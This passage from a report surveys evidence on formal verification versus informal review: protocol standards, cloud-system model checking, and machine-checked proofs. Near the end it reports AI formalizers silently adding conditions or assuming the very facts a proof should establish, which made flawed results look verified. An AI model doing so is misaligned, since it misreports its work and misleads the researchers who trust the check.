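Even with a denominator, the rate would be hard to use. An online repository that continues the Clark–Jacob collection, hosted by the French laboratory LSV, has 49 entries, and about a third are revised versions of other entries. The SPLICE/AS protocol appears in its original form, in a version that corrects two flaws, and in a third version that corrects a flaw in the second. Protocols often enter a library like this because somebody has broken or repaired them, so the proportion with flaws is a poor guide to accepted designs in general.

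NICT, a Japanese research institute, later used automatic tools to analyse 58 protocols, 51 of them from standards (*暗号プロトコルのセキュリティ評価結果をリスト化・公開*, 2015). It sorted the results into four classes: no known attack, an attack that is unrealistic for now, an attack with a workaround, and a realistic attack. These are the right distinctions, but the announcement doesn't give the number of protocols in each class.

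### What the rates measure

That leaves two collections with usable counts, and the rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | ISO/IEC 9798 (17 protocols) | ISO/IEC 11770 (33 protocols) |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack on a tested or claimed property | 6 (35%) | 7 (21%) |
| Only attacks that need no special condition | 3 (18%) | 1 (3%) |
| Claimed properties plus two newer ones | not tested | at least 19 (58%) |

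The first of the newer properties in the last row prevents someone who steals Alice's key from impersonating other people to her. The second prevents two people from sharing a key when one of them is wrong about who the other is. ISO never claimed either property for these protocols, so their absence shouldn't count as a flaw, just as Needham and Schroeder shouldn't be criticized for not considering dishonest users. All 13 protocols in part 2 cannot have the first property because they rely on shared keys.

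The second row is the fairest summary. Across both standards, 4 of the 50 protocols failed without special conditions, and 3 of those 4 share a design. The first row includes 13 protocols, but several failed only under conditions that depend on how a company sets up its servers or encodes its data. These conditions still matter, because a standard is supposed to tell people which setups are safe.

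Neither row measures how often further informal review would have failed. A good reader should have caught the flaw in 3-KA-11. The role mixups are harder to judge. In 1996 Martín Abadi and Roger Needham published a list of principles for designing protocols, which a careful reviewer could have used as a checklist. Basin and colleagues conclude that following these principles would not have prevented most of the weaknesses they found. That makes it more likely that another round of ordinary review would have missed the role mixups too.

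The rates could also be too low, because Scyther treats encryption as unbreakable and looks only at the messages in its model.

These numbers don't apply to alignment schemes. The protocols are exact sequences of messages, which is why a small team could test 33 of them, and few alignment schemes are written that precisely. But anyone analysing an alignment scheme would probably face the same difficulty that both teams met at the start. Neither standard included a threat model, and one didn't define its goals, so the researchers had to supply these before they could call anything a flaw.

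### Publication bias and impossible attacks

Analyzing a whole standard removes one source of bias, because the results include the sound protocols as well as the flawed ones. The choice of standard and the selection of studies for publication can still bias the results. The Japanese committee requested the 9798 study, so the researchers weren't just picking an easy target. But 11770 was a likely place to find flaws, since it borrowed from a standard already known to have them. The two studies also share an author and a tool, so they are limited evidence for a general rate.

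Libraries also record some attacks that can't happen. Paulson complained that researchers were rewarded for such attacks, and recalls a student presenting one that put random junk into a time stamp field. The field would have been the wrong length, and the check on the time would almost certainly have failed. The student mentioned that the attack had been accepted into a database of attacks that researchers use to test their tools.

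By a count of the AVISS results, 10 of the 36 flawed protocols fail only through type flaws, in which software mistakes one kind of data for another. These 10 include the only protocol with a newly discovered flaw and Lowe's repaired version of Needham–Schroeder. Some type flaws can occur in practice, since a name and a random number can have the same length. Whether an attack works depends on how a program encodes its data, and a library entry usually leaves out that detail.

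Simplified library entries can mislead in other ways. The 1999 study also reported attacks on ISO/IEC 9798 that Basin and colleagues reject, because the rules for time stamps and sequence numbers in part 1 of the standard prevent them. Cheminod, Cibrario Bertolotti and colleagues (*Tools for cryptographic protocols analysis*, 2009) add that each protocol exists in many versions, which people can formalize in slightly different ways, so results from different tools are often not comparable.

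Incentives can also lead people to report too few flaws. Paulson says people who verify protocols get credit for proofs as well as for flaws, which encourages them to simplify a design until they can prove it secure.

### ISO/IEC 29128

ISO and IEC also publish a standard for verifying cryptographic protocols, and they have changed what they accept as evidence. The first edition, ISO/IEC (2011), had four levels of assurance. According to NICT, the lowest accepted an informal description and argument, the second required a formal description but allowed a proof by hand, and the top two required tools. NICT thought hand proofs and tool-based proofs were not always comparable in rigor, and recommended doing both.

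The second edition, ISO/IEC (2023), dropped informal arguments and pencil-and-paper proofs. A submitter must now use an automated prover, assume a Dolev–Yao attacker, and give the model and results to an independent evaluator. Anyone must be able to inspect the prover's code and repeat its results. According to the introduction, verification "is not a guarantee of security", because the result depends on the model and the tool.

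The change shows that a standards committee no longer accepts a hand proof as sufficient, but it doesn't measure how often hand proofs are wrong. It also excludes some useful work, such as the hand proof the Stuttgart researchers were attempting when they found the audience injection attack on OAuth. The new edition covers only models that treat encryption as unbreakable, so it would also exclude the CryptoVerif proof that first revealed the ambiguity in Signal's key encodings.

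## Design flaws found by model checking in industry

Cloud companies review, test and run their own designs, whereas the committees behind these standards publish protocols for other people to build. Cloud engineers can therefore say which checks had missed a flaw before a specification exposed it. Most of the published reports concern systems that keep copies of data on many machines, where messages can arrive late and any machine can crash.

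### Amazon Web Services

Engineers in Amazon's cloud division have used formal specification since 2011. They began with TLA+, a language based on set theory and logic, and PlusCal, a variant that looks more like a programming language. By 2014 they had specified ten large systems, and Newcombe and colleagues give results for six components:

| System | Component | Lines of specification | Result |
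|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs, some needing 35-step traces |
| EBS (disk volumes) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | No bugs found; missed a liveness bug |
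| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug; confirmed that an optimization was safe |

That makes ten bugs in about 3,000 lines, not counting those in proposed changes. Newcombe and colleagues picked these examples from their more complex systems, so finding flaws in five of six components doesn't give a failure rate as the ISO standards figures do. The bug in S3's background redistribution also appears to be the one the team already knew about, whose reviewed fix didn't work.

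DynamoDB is the most informative case because one engineer, Tim Rath, used both informal and formal methods on the same design. He had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and his informal proofs had exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, confirmed one small, complicated part of the algorithm. When it checked the rest, it found the data-loss bug, which takes 35 steps to trigger. It later found two serious bugs in other algorithms.

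Rath believes that the specifications took less time than the informal proofs and were more reliable. The time comparison slightly favors the specifications, since Rath wrote the proofs first and knew the design much better by the time he specified it. But writing the proofs had also removed the easier bugs, so the model checker was run on a design with fewer bugs.

Two other engineers, Michael Deardeuff and Chris Newcombe, independently specified the same new algorithm. Their specifications differed considerably in style, but both revealed the same critical bug. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that finding the bug didn't depend on how one person described the design.

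Amazon's engineers also value specifications that expose only ambiguities. In a passage that Brooker (2024) quotes, an Amazon team described three ways it had used TLA+ and judged precise documentation perhaps the most useful.

### Chord

Newcombe had assumed, like many engineers, that formal methods suited only tiny problems. He changed his mind after reading Pamela Zave's work on Chord, a protocol that lets many computers store data together without a central server.

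Each Chord member gets a number, computed from its network address, and the members form a ring in numerical order. A member stores the data whose keys fall between the previous member's number and its own. It keeps a pointer to the next member, called its successor, and a short list of later successors in case the first one fails. Because members can join or fail at any time, each one regularly repairs its pointers, partly by checking with its successor whether a new member has joined between them. If joins and failures stop for long enough, these repairs are meant to restore a single ordered ring containing every member.

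The papers that introduced Chord in 2001 and 2003 claimed "provable correctness" for it, and a related paper listed invariants of the repair process. Chord became one of the most cited designs in computer science, and in 2011 it won an award for lasting influence. A year later, Zave's *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* reported that none of seven claimed invariants held for the original version. Three of the violations only make some lookups fail until the protocol repairs itself, but the other four cause damage that it can never repair.

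One of those four invariants says that the network never splits into separate rings. Here is how it can fail when each member lists two successors:

| Step | Event | Successors listed by member 25 | Successors listed by member 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 and 60 are the only members | 60, 25 | 25, 60 |
| 2 | 31 joins between 25 and 60, and 19 joins between 60 and 25 | 31, 25 | 19, 60 |
| 3 | 31 and 19 both fail | 25 | 60 |

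At step 1 each member is its own second successor, because the ring has only two members. At step 2 the first entries change, but the separate operation that updates the second entries hasn't run yet. When the new members fail, 25 and 60 fall back on their second entries, so each points to itself and has no record of the other. Any ring with an even number of members can split in a similar way.

Needham's defense of his protocol doesn't apply here, because Zave used the same assumptions about failures as the original papers. The reviewers questioned her about this before accepting the result. She had already suspected a problem from reading the proofs, which contained undefined terms and unstated assumptions, so informal review had at least raised doubts.

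The tool deserves only part of the credit for this result. Zave wrote the protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy, another specification language with its own checker, but the checker could only search sequences of fewer than five events, and a typical counterexample had about 20. She found these by hand, working backward from a broken state, and then used the tool to confirm them. She knew where to look because attempts to state an invariant that held had repeatedly failed.

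How much the flaws matter in practice is less clear. A public review printed with the paper notes that real systems may have other ways of dealing with a broken ring, such as restarting isolated machines. Critics said the flaws were either obvious and fixed by everyone who built Chord, or extremely unlikely to cause trouble. Zave replies in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (2016) that at least one published implementation kept some of the original flaws and that people had reported Chord systems to be unreliable, but she doesn't trace any outage to the flaws.

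The same paper gives a corrected version and describes a flaw that Zave's 2012 analysis had missed. Chord starts with one member. Suppose 48 is that member, 37 and 62 join, and each fills both entries of its successor list with 48. If 48 then fails, 37 and 62 cannot find each other. The corrected protocol must start with at least $r+1$ members, where $r$ is the length of the successor lists. It also keeps those lists full and has each member check that another is alive before pointing to it.

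Zave needed a long search to find an invariant strong enough to prove this version correct. The final one has two parts:

- Every successor list contains at least one live member.
- At least $r+1$ members are "principal", meaning that nobody's list skips over them. (A member 27 that lists 29 and 34 skips over 30, so 30 isn't principal.)

Together these imply all four properties needed for repair. Lists usually have two to five entries, so three to six principal members are enough to protect a network of millions. Zave checked the design by machine for up to nine possible members and lists of up to three entries, then proved it correct by hand for any size. One step of the hand proof was wrong, but the theorem still holds with the replacement step on her web page, *How to Make Chord Correct*.

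### Newer reports from Amazon and Microsoft

Many Amazon engineers struggled with TLA+, according to Brooker and Desai, so since 2019 the company has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. A team used it to redesign S3 so that reading a file after a change would always return the new version, which S3 hadn't previously guaranteed. Brooker and Desai say that P helped remove "several design-level bugs" early. They don't describe the bugs or say what review the design had already received, so this is weaker evidence than the DynamoDB case. Since 2023 Amazon has had a tool that compares logs from running systems with the P specification, which gives a partial check that the code matches the design.

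Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework keeps copies of a tamper-resistant record on several machines, using a modified version of Raft, a widely used protocol for agreeing on the order of entries in a shared log. The software was already in production and had extensive tests when Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) reported six serious bugs in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*. Five of the bugs violated safety and one violated liveness. As far as the researchers know, none had affected a customer.

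One bug affected leader elections held while the set of machines was changing. The winner should need a majority of the old set and a majority of the new one, but the code required only a majority of the two sets combined. Suppose the machines are A, B and C, and an operator is replacing A and B with D and E. D has received the change and collects votes from A, D and E, three of the five machines in the combined set. B hasn't received the change and collects votes from B and C, two of the original three. Both become leader at once and can commit conflicting entries. The correct rule would have stopped D, which had only one vote from the old set. Operators had always added or removed one machine at a time, which happened to prevent the problem.

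A model checker found this bug after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. People noticed some of the others first. For example, while comparing the code with the specification, the team saw that the code omitted a check that the Raft paper describes. A careful reader could have caught this by comparing the code with the paper. The fix passed every test and went into the product, but months later a revised specification showed that the fix was unsafe too.

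Another bug had been occurring in the team's existing tests, but their checks were too weak to reveal it. The team found it through trace validation, which records what the software does and checks whether the specification allows it. Setting this up took about two months of an engineer's time. Before that, the specification and the code had reflected different people's understanding of the protocol. The team had been correcting errors that existed only in the specification, while the code had bugs that checking the specification couldn't reveal.

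Howard and colleagues were surprised by how many bugs people spotted while writing the specification or comparing it with the code. Sometimes an engineer suspected a piece of code but couldn't confirm the problem because the counterexample was too long to work out on a whiteboard, and the model checker could settle the question quickly. Because people noticed or suspected these bugs without the model checker, it is harder to separate the contribution of the formal language from that of close reading.

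### ZooKeeper and the level of detail

ZooKeeper is open-source software that other distributed systems use to store shared settings and coordinate their work. It already had an official TLA+ specification when Ouyang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, examined it. They found six severe bugs, four of them new:

| Bug | Consequence | Steps to trigger | Seconds to find | Detail that the specification needed |
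|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-3023 (known) | A machine fails to catch up | 13 | 11 | Separate threads |
| ZK-4394 (known) | A machine fails to catch up | 20 | 9 | None beyond the official version |
| ZK-4643 | Data loss | 21 | 17 | Updates that a crash can interrupt |
| ZK-4646 | Data loss | 21 | 109 | Separate threads |
| ZK-4685 | Machines fail to catch up | 12 | 10 | Separate threads |
| ZK-4712 | Inconsistent data | 13 | 11 | Separate threads |

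The official specification could have revealed only one of these flaws, because it treated several operations as single steps when the real code carried them out in stages or on separate threads. In ZK-4643, for example, the flaw was in how followers switch to a new leader. Each follower has to record the number of the leader's term and copy the leader's history. The published protocol requires the follower to do both in one indivisible step, but the code recorded the term first. A follower that crashed between the two steps could restart with the new term and the old history. It could then become leader and make the other machines delete data that users had already been told was safe.

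The flaw came from an optimization in the code, not from the published design, so checking a specification of the design alone would have missed it. But adding every detail of the code would have made the search impossibly long, since the model checker couldn't finish even the official specification in ten days. Ouyang and colleagues described one part of the system in detail and simplified the rest, though someone still had to choose which part to detail.

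They also checked four code changes that developers had proposed as fixes, and within five minutes model checking found that each one violated a required property. This result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because at least one of the changes was meant to fix only some of the bugs, and the check counted any violation. An earlier fix that the maintainers had accepted is clearer evidence, because it left the original problem in place and created a new one. Ouyang and colleagues eventually changed the protocol so that a follower copies the history before recording the term, which makes the indivisible step unnecessary.

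Faulty fixes recur in these reports. *Industrial Use of TLA+*, a collection of engineers' accounts compiled by Lamport, who created the language, includes another from Kafka, a system for passing streams of data between programs. Jason Gustafson found four cases in which Kafka could have lost data, and then found that his own first fix had a subtle bug. Fixes test informal review fairly well, because the people writing and reading them already know where the problem is and what can go wrong.

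### Which systems get reported

Engineers chose almost all of these systems because they were complex, important or already causing problems. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer, 2024) examined 16 industrial reports published between 2013 and 2023. All 16 reported benefits, but Bögli and colleagues warn that the sample probably favors success stories. Seven of the 16 cite the Amazon report. Accounts of disappointing results are hard to find, although *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again* (ahelwer.ca, 2025) describes a kind of TLA+ consulting contract that went less well than hoped.

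Lamport's collection has the same bias, but it includes an unusual case in which suspicion of a flaw did not prompt the check. A Microsoft team had carefully designed a lock-free data structure, reviewed the code thoroughly and stress-tested it for days. The team was confident that the design was correct and wrote a specification only to practice PlusCal, but the model checker found a safety violation. Even so, Lamport might never have heard the story if the checker had found nothing.

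None of these reports included a comparison group, so, as in the DynamoDB case, their claim that no other method would have worked is a judgment. Two of Lamport's other stories bear on this claim. During the development of the Xbox 360, a TLA+ model revealed a bug in the design of the console's memory system. When told about it, IBM, which was making the chips, said that it couldn't happen. A couple of weeks later, IBM agreed that the bug was real and that its tests would have missed it. In the other story, an engineer modeled the search software Elasticsearch and found a bug that no user had reported. Developers fixed it in the next version, and then somebody still running the old version hit the same bug. This confirms that the flaw mattered in real use, but also shows that ordinary operation would have exposed it eventually.

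### Overload failures

Amazon's engineers state clearly what their specifications don't cover. The missed liveness bug was a simple omission, but self-sustaining overload is a deeper problem.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80. It pauses for a few seconds, a backlog builds up, and the programs sending requests give up waiting and try again. If each request is sent three times, the server receives 240 a second. It spends its time answering requests whose senders have already given up, so the senders keep retrying. Even after the pause ends, the server may not recover until new requests fall below about 33 a second.

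A system can stop doing anything useful for customers even though no part of it has broken a rule and it isn't permanently stuck, so the usual safety and liveness properties can all still hold. Engineers could add a property that limits response time. Newcombe and colleagues rejected this because their disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee timing, and because a brief slowdown is acceptable while a long one isn't. Over-optimizing a reward model might be hard to specify for a similar reason, since the answers get worse gradually and no single step is clearly wrong.

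In 2014 Newcombe and colleagues knew of no practical way to predict such failures from a specification. Brooker and Desai now rank them among the most important causes of cloud outages, and say engineers still commonly recommend the retry rules that produce them. Amazon's engineers sometimes add probabilities to existing TLA+ or P models so they can estimate response times through simulation. Brooker and Desai call the available tools immature and this kind of modeling expensive and complex.

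## Errors found when accepted proofs are checked by machine

Many alignment proposals are arguments that a scheme will work if certain assumptions hold, so mistakes in accepted arguments are more relevant evidence than bugs in cloud software. Attempts to produce machine-checked proofs have exposed errors that had gone undetected for years in the analysis of an aircraft algorithm, the security proof of a signature scheme and a famous piece of philosophy.

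### Clock synchronization

Some aircraft carry several identical flight computers, which vote on each command so that one broken computer can't control the plane. Their clocks have to agree closely, or the computers will vote on different things. One broken clock can make the working clocks disagree more. Suppose computers A and C have working clocks that read 2:00 and 2:01, but computer B's broken clock shows 1:58 to A and 2:03 to C. A sets its clock back a little, C sets its clock forward, and the gap between them grows.

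In 1985 Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith published an algorithm that prevents this. Each computer regularly measures how far every other clock differs from its own, counts any difference of $\Delta$ or more as zero, and adjusts its clock by the average. Let $\delta$ be the largest permitted gap between two working clocks, and $\varepsilon$ the largest error in measuring a difference between them. Two working computers' estimates of a third working clock can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and their estimates of a broken one by at most $\delta + 2\Delta$. With $n$ clocks, $m$ of them broken, the working clocks stay within $\delta$ of each other if

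$$\frac{(n-m)\,2\varepsilon + m(\delta + 2\Delta)}{n} \le \delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge 2\varepsilon + \frac{2m\Delta}{n-m}.$$

This sketch ignores clock drift and the differences in when the computers adjust their clocks. The full proof handles both with five lemmas and an induction. John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke wanted to implement the algorithm, but after studying the proof for several days they couldn't convince themselves of every detail. In 1988 they began a machine-checked version. In *Formal Verification of a Fault Tolerant Clock Synchronization Algorithm* (1989), they reported that four of the five lemmas were false or otherwise flawed, and that the main induction was wrong.

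The induction is supposed to show that if working clocks are within $\delta$ of each other in one period, they will be within $\delta$ in the next. Lamport and Melliar-Smith dropped some very small terms to simplify the calculations, so they showed only that the gap between clocks in the next period would be *approximately* less than $\delta$. The argument can't be repeated for the period after that, because the small excesses might add up.

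The first lemma had a different problem. A working clock is guaranteed to keep good time only during a certain interval, but the assumptions allowed a computer to measure a difference so large that it pointed to a time outside that interval. The clock might show anything at that time, so the measurement could pass as accurate by luck. Rushby and von Henke fixed this by adding an assumption that limits the size of a measured difference. Anyone who builds the system now has to show that the hardware meets this assumption.

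The flaws did not invalidate the algorithm, and the corrected condition on $\delta$ has two small extra terms. Rushby and von Henke (1993), in *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems*, credit the substance of every argument to the original paper. They also admit that the flaws are obvious once pointed out, but as far as they know, nobody had pointed them out in the years since publication. After days of reading, they themselves had doubts but could not say what was wrong. They spent a little over a person-month on the first formal version, far more time than on the reading.

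Rushby and von Henke doubt that writing the algorithm in a formal language would have achieved much without the proof, because the original paper had already stated it quite precisely. At Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, engineers found many problems while writing specifications. This is probably because the clock algorithm began as mathematics, while the cloud designs began as prose and code. Most alignment schemes also begin as prose and code.

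William Young, who repeated the proof with another prover, pointed out that the formal version also had a flaw. Its first definition of a good clock used a strict inequality that a perfect clock couldn't satisfy.

### The signature proof behind Dilithium

Dilithium is a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, selected it and three other algorithms from 69 candidates in a competition that began in 2016. Its security proof therefore received more scrutiny than most in cryptography.

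The scheme uses a technique called Fiat–Shamir with aborts. To sign a message $m$:

1. The signer generates a random value $w$.
2. The signer computes a challenge $c = H(w, m)$, where $H$ is a hash function.
3. The signer uses the secret key to compute a response $z$. For some challenges, a response would leak information about the key, so the signer abandons the attempt and starts again with a new $w$.
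4. If the response is safe to publish, the signature is $(w, z)$.

The proof has to show that seeing genuine signatures doesn't help an attacker forge new ones, so it replaces them with fakes made without the key. If the attacker can't tell the difference, the genuine signatures can't have been much help. To make the fakes possible, cryptographers treat $H$ as a table of random entries and allow the proof to overwrite an entry, as long as the attacker is unlikely to notice. One step picks the challenge at random and then writes it into the table, but only for the attempt that succeeds. In the published proofs, cryptographers treated this step as harmless because the attacker never sees the abandoned attempts.

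But the step changes the table. Suppose half of all challenges force the signer to abandon the attempt. In the real scheme, the entry for the first $w$ is a random challenge, so it is usable half the time. In the altered version, the first attempt succeeds half the time, and the proof then writes a usable challenge into the table. When the first attempt fails, the proof discards the bad challenge and leaves the old random entry, which is usable half the time. The entry is therefore usable three-quarters of the time. An attacker who guessed $w$ and looked up the entry might notice the difference, so the proof has to show how unlikely this is.

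The gap appeared in Vadim Lyubashevsky's 2012 proof and in a 2018 proof by Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner that extended the result to quantum attackers. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues found it while formalizing a variant of the 2018 proof. *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium* reports that Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner confirmed the gap and that there seems to be no simple patch. The new proof first overwrites the entries for every attempt, then separately bounds the effect of restoring the abandoned ones. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues checked the version for ordinary attackers in about 6,000 lines of EasyCrypt, but had to prove the quantum version by hand because EasyCrypt couldn't yet handle it.

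The conclusion still holds, but with a worse bound than the one claimed in 2018. Dilithium's parameters have enough slack to still reach the security levels its designers claimed. The bound in the 2012 paper was still correct, because a loose calculation elsewhere had left room for the missing term.

Barbosa and colleagues believe that formal verification of any of the affected papers would have exposed the gap sooner. That is plausible, but Devevey, Fallahpour and colleagues found the same gap at the same time, apparently by hand. In *A Detailed Analysis of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts*, they traced it through at least five papers and noted that a 2017 paper seemed to identify the difficulty without fully resolving it. Lee (2023) announced Barbosa and colleagues' result on NIST's discussion forum in March and acknowledged the concurrent discovery.

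Devevey and colleagues also found two more errors in the 2018 proof. One step required challenges to be independent, but two attempts might use the same $w$ and therefore the same challenge. Another step counted the fakes needed to answer requests for signatures, but not those also needed when an attacker looks up a hash value. Barbosa and colleagues credit the other team with finding both errors. The case shows that formalization caught a flaw that 11 years of ordinary review had missed. It doesn't show that informal review couldn't have caught it, since one careful rereading found that flaw and the two others.

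### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument is an attempt to prove that God exists from definitions and axioms alone. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote one in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Another logician, Dana Scott, discussed a slightly different version in a seminar, and philosophers have written about the argument ever since.

Gödel's basic term is a "positive" property, which he left undefined. A God-like being has every positive property. The contradiction comes from these axioms and definitions:

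- For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that property is positive too.
- A property is an *essence* of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, something must exist that has that essence.
- Necessary existence is positive.

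These look reasonable enough to someone reading them quickly. They lead to a contradiction as follows:

1. Consider the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so "everything that is different from itself is green" is true for lack of exceptions. The same works for any property in place of green, so this empty property necessarily implies every other.
2. It therefore fits the definition of an essence of every thing.
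3. If a thing had necessary existence, something would have to exist that is different from itself. That is impossible, so nothing can have necessary existence.
4. Necessary existence is then an empty property too, and it implies every property, including being different from oneself and being identical to oneself.
5. Necessary existence is positive, so both of those properties are positive. But each is the negation of the other, and the first axiom allows only one to be positive.

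Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that in 2013 the automatic theorem prover Leo-II found a contradiction in the axioms of Gödel's 1970 version of the argument, which had gone unnoticed since the early 1970s. Anything follows from contradictory axioms, so these could also prove that God doesn't exist. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo then needed a lot of time to understand the prover's output and reconstruct it in Isabelle.

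The repair is to require that a thing actually have its essences, which rules out the empty property. Scott's version already included this clause. He added it because it seemed natural, not knowing about the contradiction. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, point out that some of Gödel's earlier notes also include it. A program that searches for models confirmed that the repaired axioms can all be true together by finding a model with one possible world and one being. The provers still couldn't complete Gödel's proof until Benzmüller and Scott formalized a footnote, which extends an axiom about combining two positive properties to any number of them.

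People disagree about how much of this was new. In *Odifreddi* (2022), a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Timothy Chow wrote that people already knew about the bug and its fix, and that the prover's contribution was to show how bad the bug was. Benzmüller replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had previously reported the inconsistency. Both seem to be right, because the philosopher Robert Adams had noticed that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, and that this had undesirable consequences, but hadn't said that the axioms contradicted each other.

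Alignment theory also has informal terms that people turn into definitions. A prover could check whether those definitions are compatible, but not whether they capture the right idea. For example, the best-known objection to Gödel's argument is that its axioms make every truth necessary, so nothing could have been otherwise. Critics knew this before anyone used a prover on the argument, and it affects Scott's version too. A consistency check would not have revealed the problem, because the axioms can be consistent and still have this consequence.

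A later dispute about the argument is better evidence that discussion can go wrong. The philosopher C. Anthony Anderson had modified the axioms to avoid that objection. Petr Hájek then claimed that two of Anderson's axioms were redundant, meaning that the others already implied them. Anderson and a colleague replied that this was true only if the same individuals exist in every possible world, and Hájek apparently accepted the correction. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, had provers check both readings and found that Hájek had been right in the first place. The experts had discussed the exact point in print and settled on the wrong answer. (Under a third reading, which mixes the two, one of the axioms is not redundant, but the argument no longer proves that God exists.)

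### How AI has changed the cost

These projects needed people who knew both the subject and the proof software. According to *PaperFormalizer* (2026), formalizing a paper by hand can still take such a person weeks. AI systems can now write most of a formalization, and in 2026 they formalized results as difficult as Fermat's Last Theorem.

A programming-languages student at the University of Washington describes a small example in UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*. The student had submitted a paper on how computers round numbers and wanted to check its eight theorems, but had little experience with proof assistants. Claude Opus 4.7 formalized all eight in nearly two workdays, producing more than 5,000 lines of Lean and using over a third of a weekly subscription allowance.

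Most of that time went on problems in the paper. The student noticed that the AI had added conditions to some theorems and asked it to remove them. The AI eventually returned a counterexample, which showed that the paper hadn't fully defined one kind of rounding. After the student fixed the definition, the AI found another counterexample, and this time the theorem did need an extra condition. If the student hadn't compared the Lean statements with the paper, the added conditions would have hidden both problems.

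*Lean4 formalization of "A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI"*, from the security company zkSecurity, reports no serious flaws in the cryptography paper it checked. A researcher there used two AI tools to formalize the paper, which a colleague had written, over about a month and a half of part-time work. The formal version leaves one cited result unproved and adds a small condition that makes no practical difference. The researcher hadn't expected to find serious flaws, partly because a reader had already caught a mistake in an earlier draft.

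Larger projects give a better idea of the cost. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, used AI agents to formalize 20 papers on mathematical optimization. The agents used between 11 million and 275 million tokens per paper (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the average works out to about 111 million. They produced a complete Lean proof for every paper. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the originals and found that 21 of 494 did not match. (The figures for individual papers add up to 24 of 497.)

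These mismatches are errors in translation rather than in the published papers, but they limit what a successful check can reveal. When the agents repeatedly failed to prove something, the system could add an assumption. Sometimes this restored a condition that the paper had stated elsewhere. In another case, the agents had assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to establish. An AI that is allowed to add assumptions can turn a broken proof into a valid one without anyone noticing the flaw, so experts still need to spend time reading the statements.

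Progress in formalizing hard papers has been quick. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), AI agents formalized all seven target theorems from two recent papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, proving 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle, the commercial tool that zkSecurity had used, failed on both papers after tens of hours. Most theorems in alignment theory are probably no harder than the Erdős theorems, and researchers have already used Lean to check one about debate. Turning a scheme's prose into a theorem will often be harder than checking the theorem.

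### How often published papers contain errors

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of errors across a large, representative set of papers. The closest evidence comes from projects that formalized several papers each. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), an AI system produced machine-checked proofs of the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It found a gap in the published proof of one of the five STOC papers, but the sample is far too small and selective to generalize from. The system also assumed earlier papers' results without checking them, so it would have missed errors in those.

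*EconCSLib* (2026) covers research on the border of economics and computer science. Its formalizations revealed minor bugs, unstated assumptions, and true theorems with incorrect proofs, but no fatal mistakes in published papers. The AI found new proofs for those theorems. According to the project's write-up, formalization could find such issues in many papers and overwhelm the field with corrections.

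That warning is a reason to record how serious each error is as well as how many there are. In the table, "survived" refers to the main conclusion.

| Kind of error | Example | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| False theorem that no modest repair can save | None in these cases | – |
| Missing assumption | Clock synchronization | The algorithm, with a new requirement for the hardware |
| Missing assumption | Rounding | The theorem, with an extra condition |
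| Contradictory premises | Gödel's 1970 axioms | The argument, with one more clause in a definition |
| Broken proof, weaker result | Fiat–Shamir with aborts | Dilithium's claimed security levels |
| Broken proof, same result | Some papers in *EconCSLib* | The theorem, with a new proof |

The first row is empty partly because of how people chose these papers. Rushby and von Henke wanted to use the clock algorithm, and NIST had already chosen Dilithium after years of attempts to break the candidates. People tend to formalize results they believe, and good researchers are often right about a theorem even when the proof has a gap. Accepted claims can fail more badly, as the claim that Chord was provably correct did.

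A broken proof of a true theorem may make no practical difference to someone using the result, but a missing assumption can matter a great deal, because somebody has to ensure that it holds. Engineers can measure whether a flight computer's clock readings stay within a limit. If an alignment argument needs a new assumption about how a human judge reasons or what a model learned in training, there may be no comparable test.

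## Comparisons between formal methods and informal review

In most of these cases, people who already wanted to use formal methods chose a design or a proof, checked it and reported what they found. A comparison with another way of doing the same job would be better evidence of what the formal work added. Researchers have run a few such comparisons, mostly against testing or ordinary programming rather than expert review.

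### Students programming an elevator

In 2002 Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson reported an experiment in which small teams of undergraduates wrote a program to simulate elevators. Six teams had taken a curriculum that included formal methods, and their instructors asked them for a formal specification as well as a program. Another 11 teams had taken the ordinary curriculum. All six teams trained in formal methods wrote programs that passed all six test cases, but only five of the other 11 did. Sobel and Clarkson concluded that formal analysis had caused the difference.

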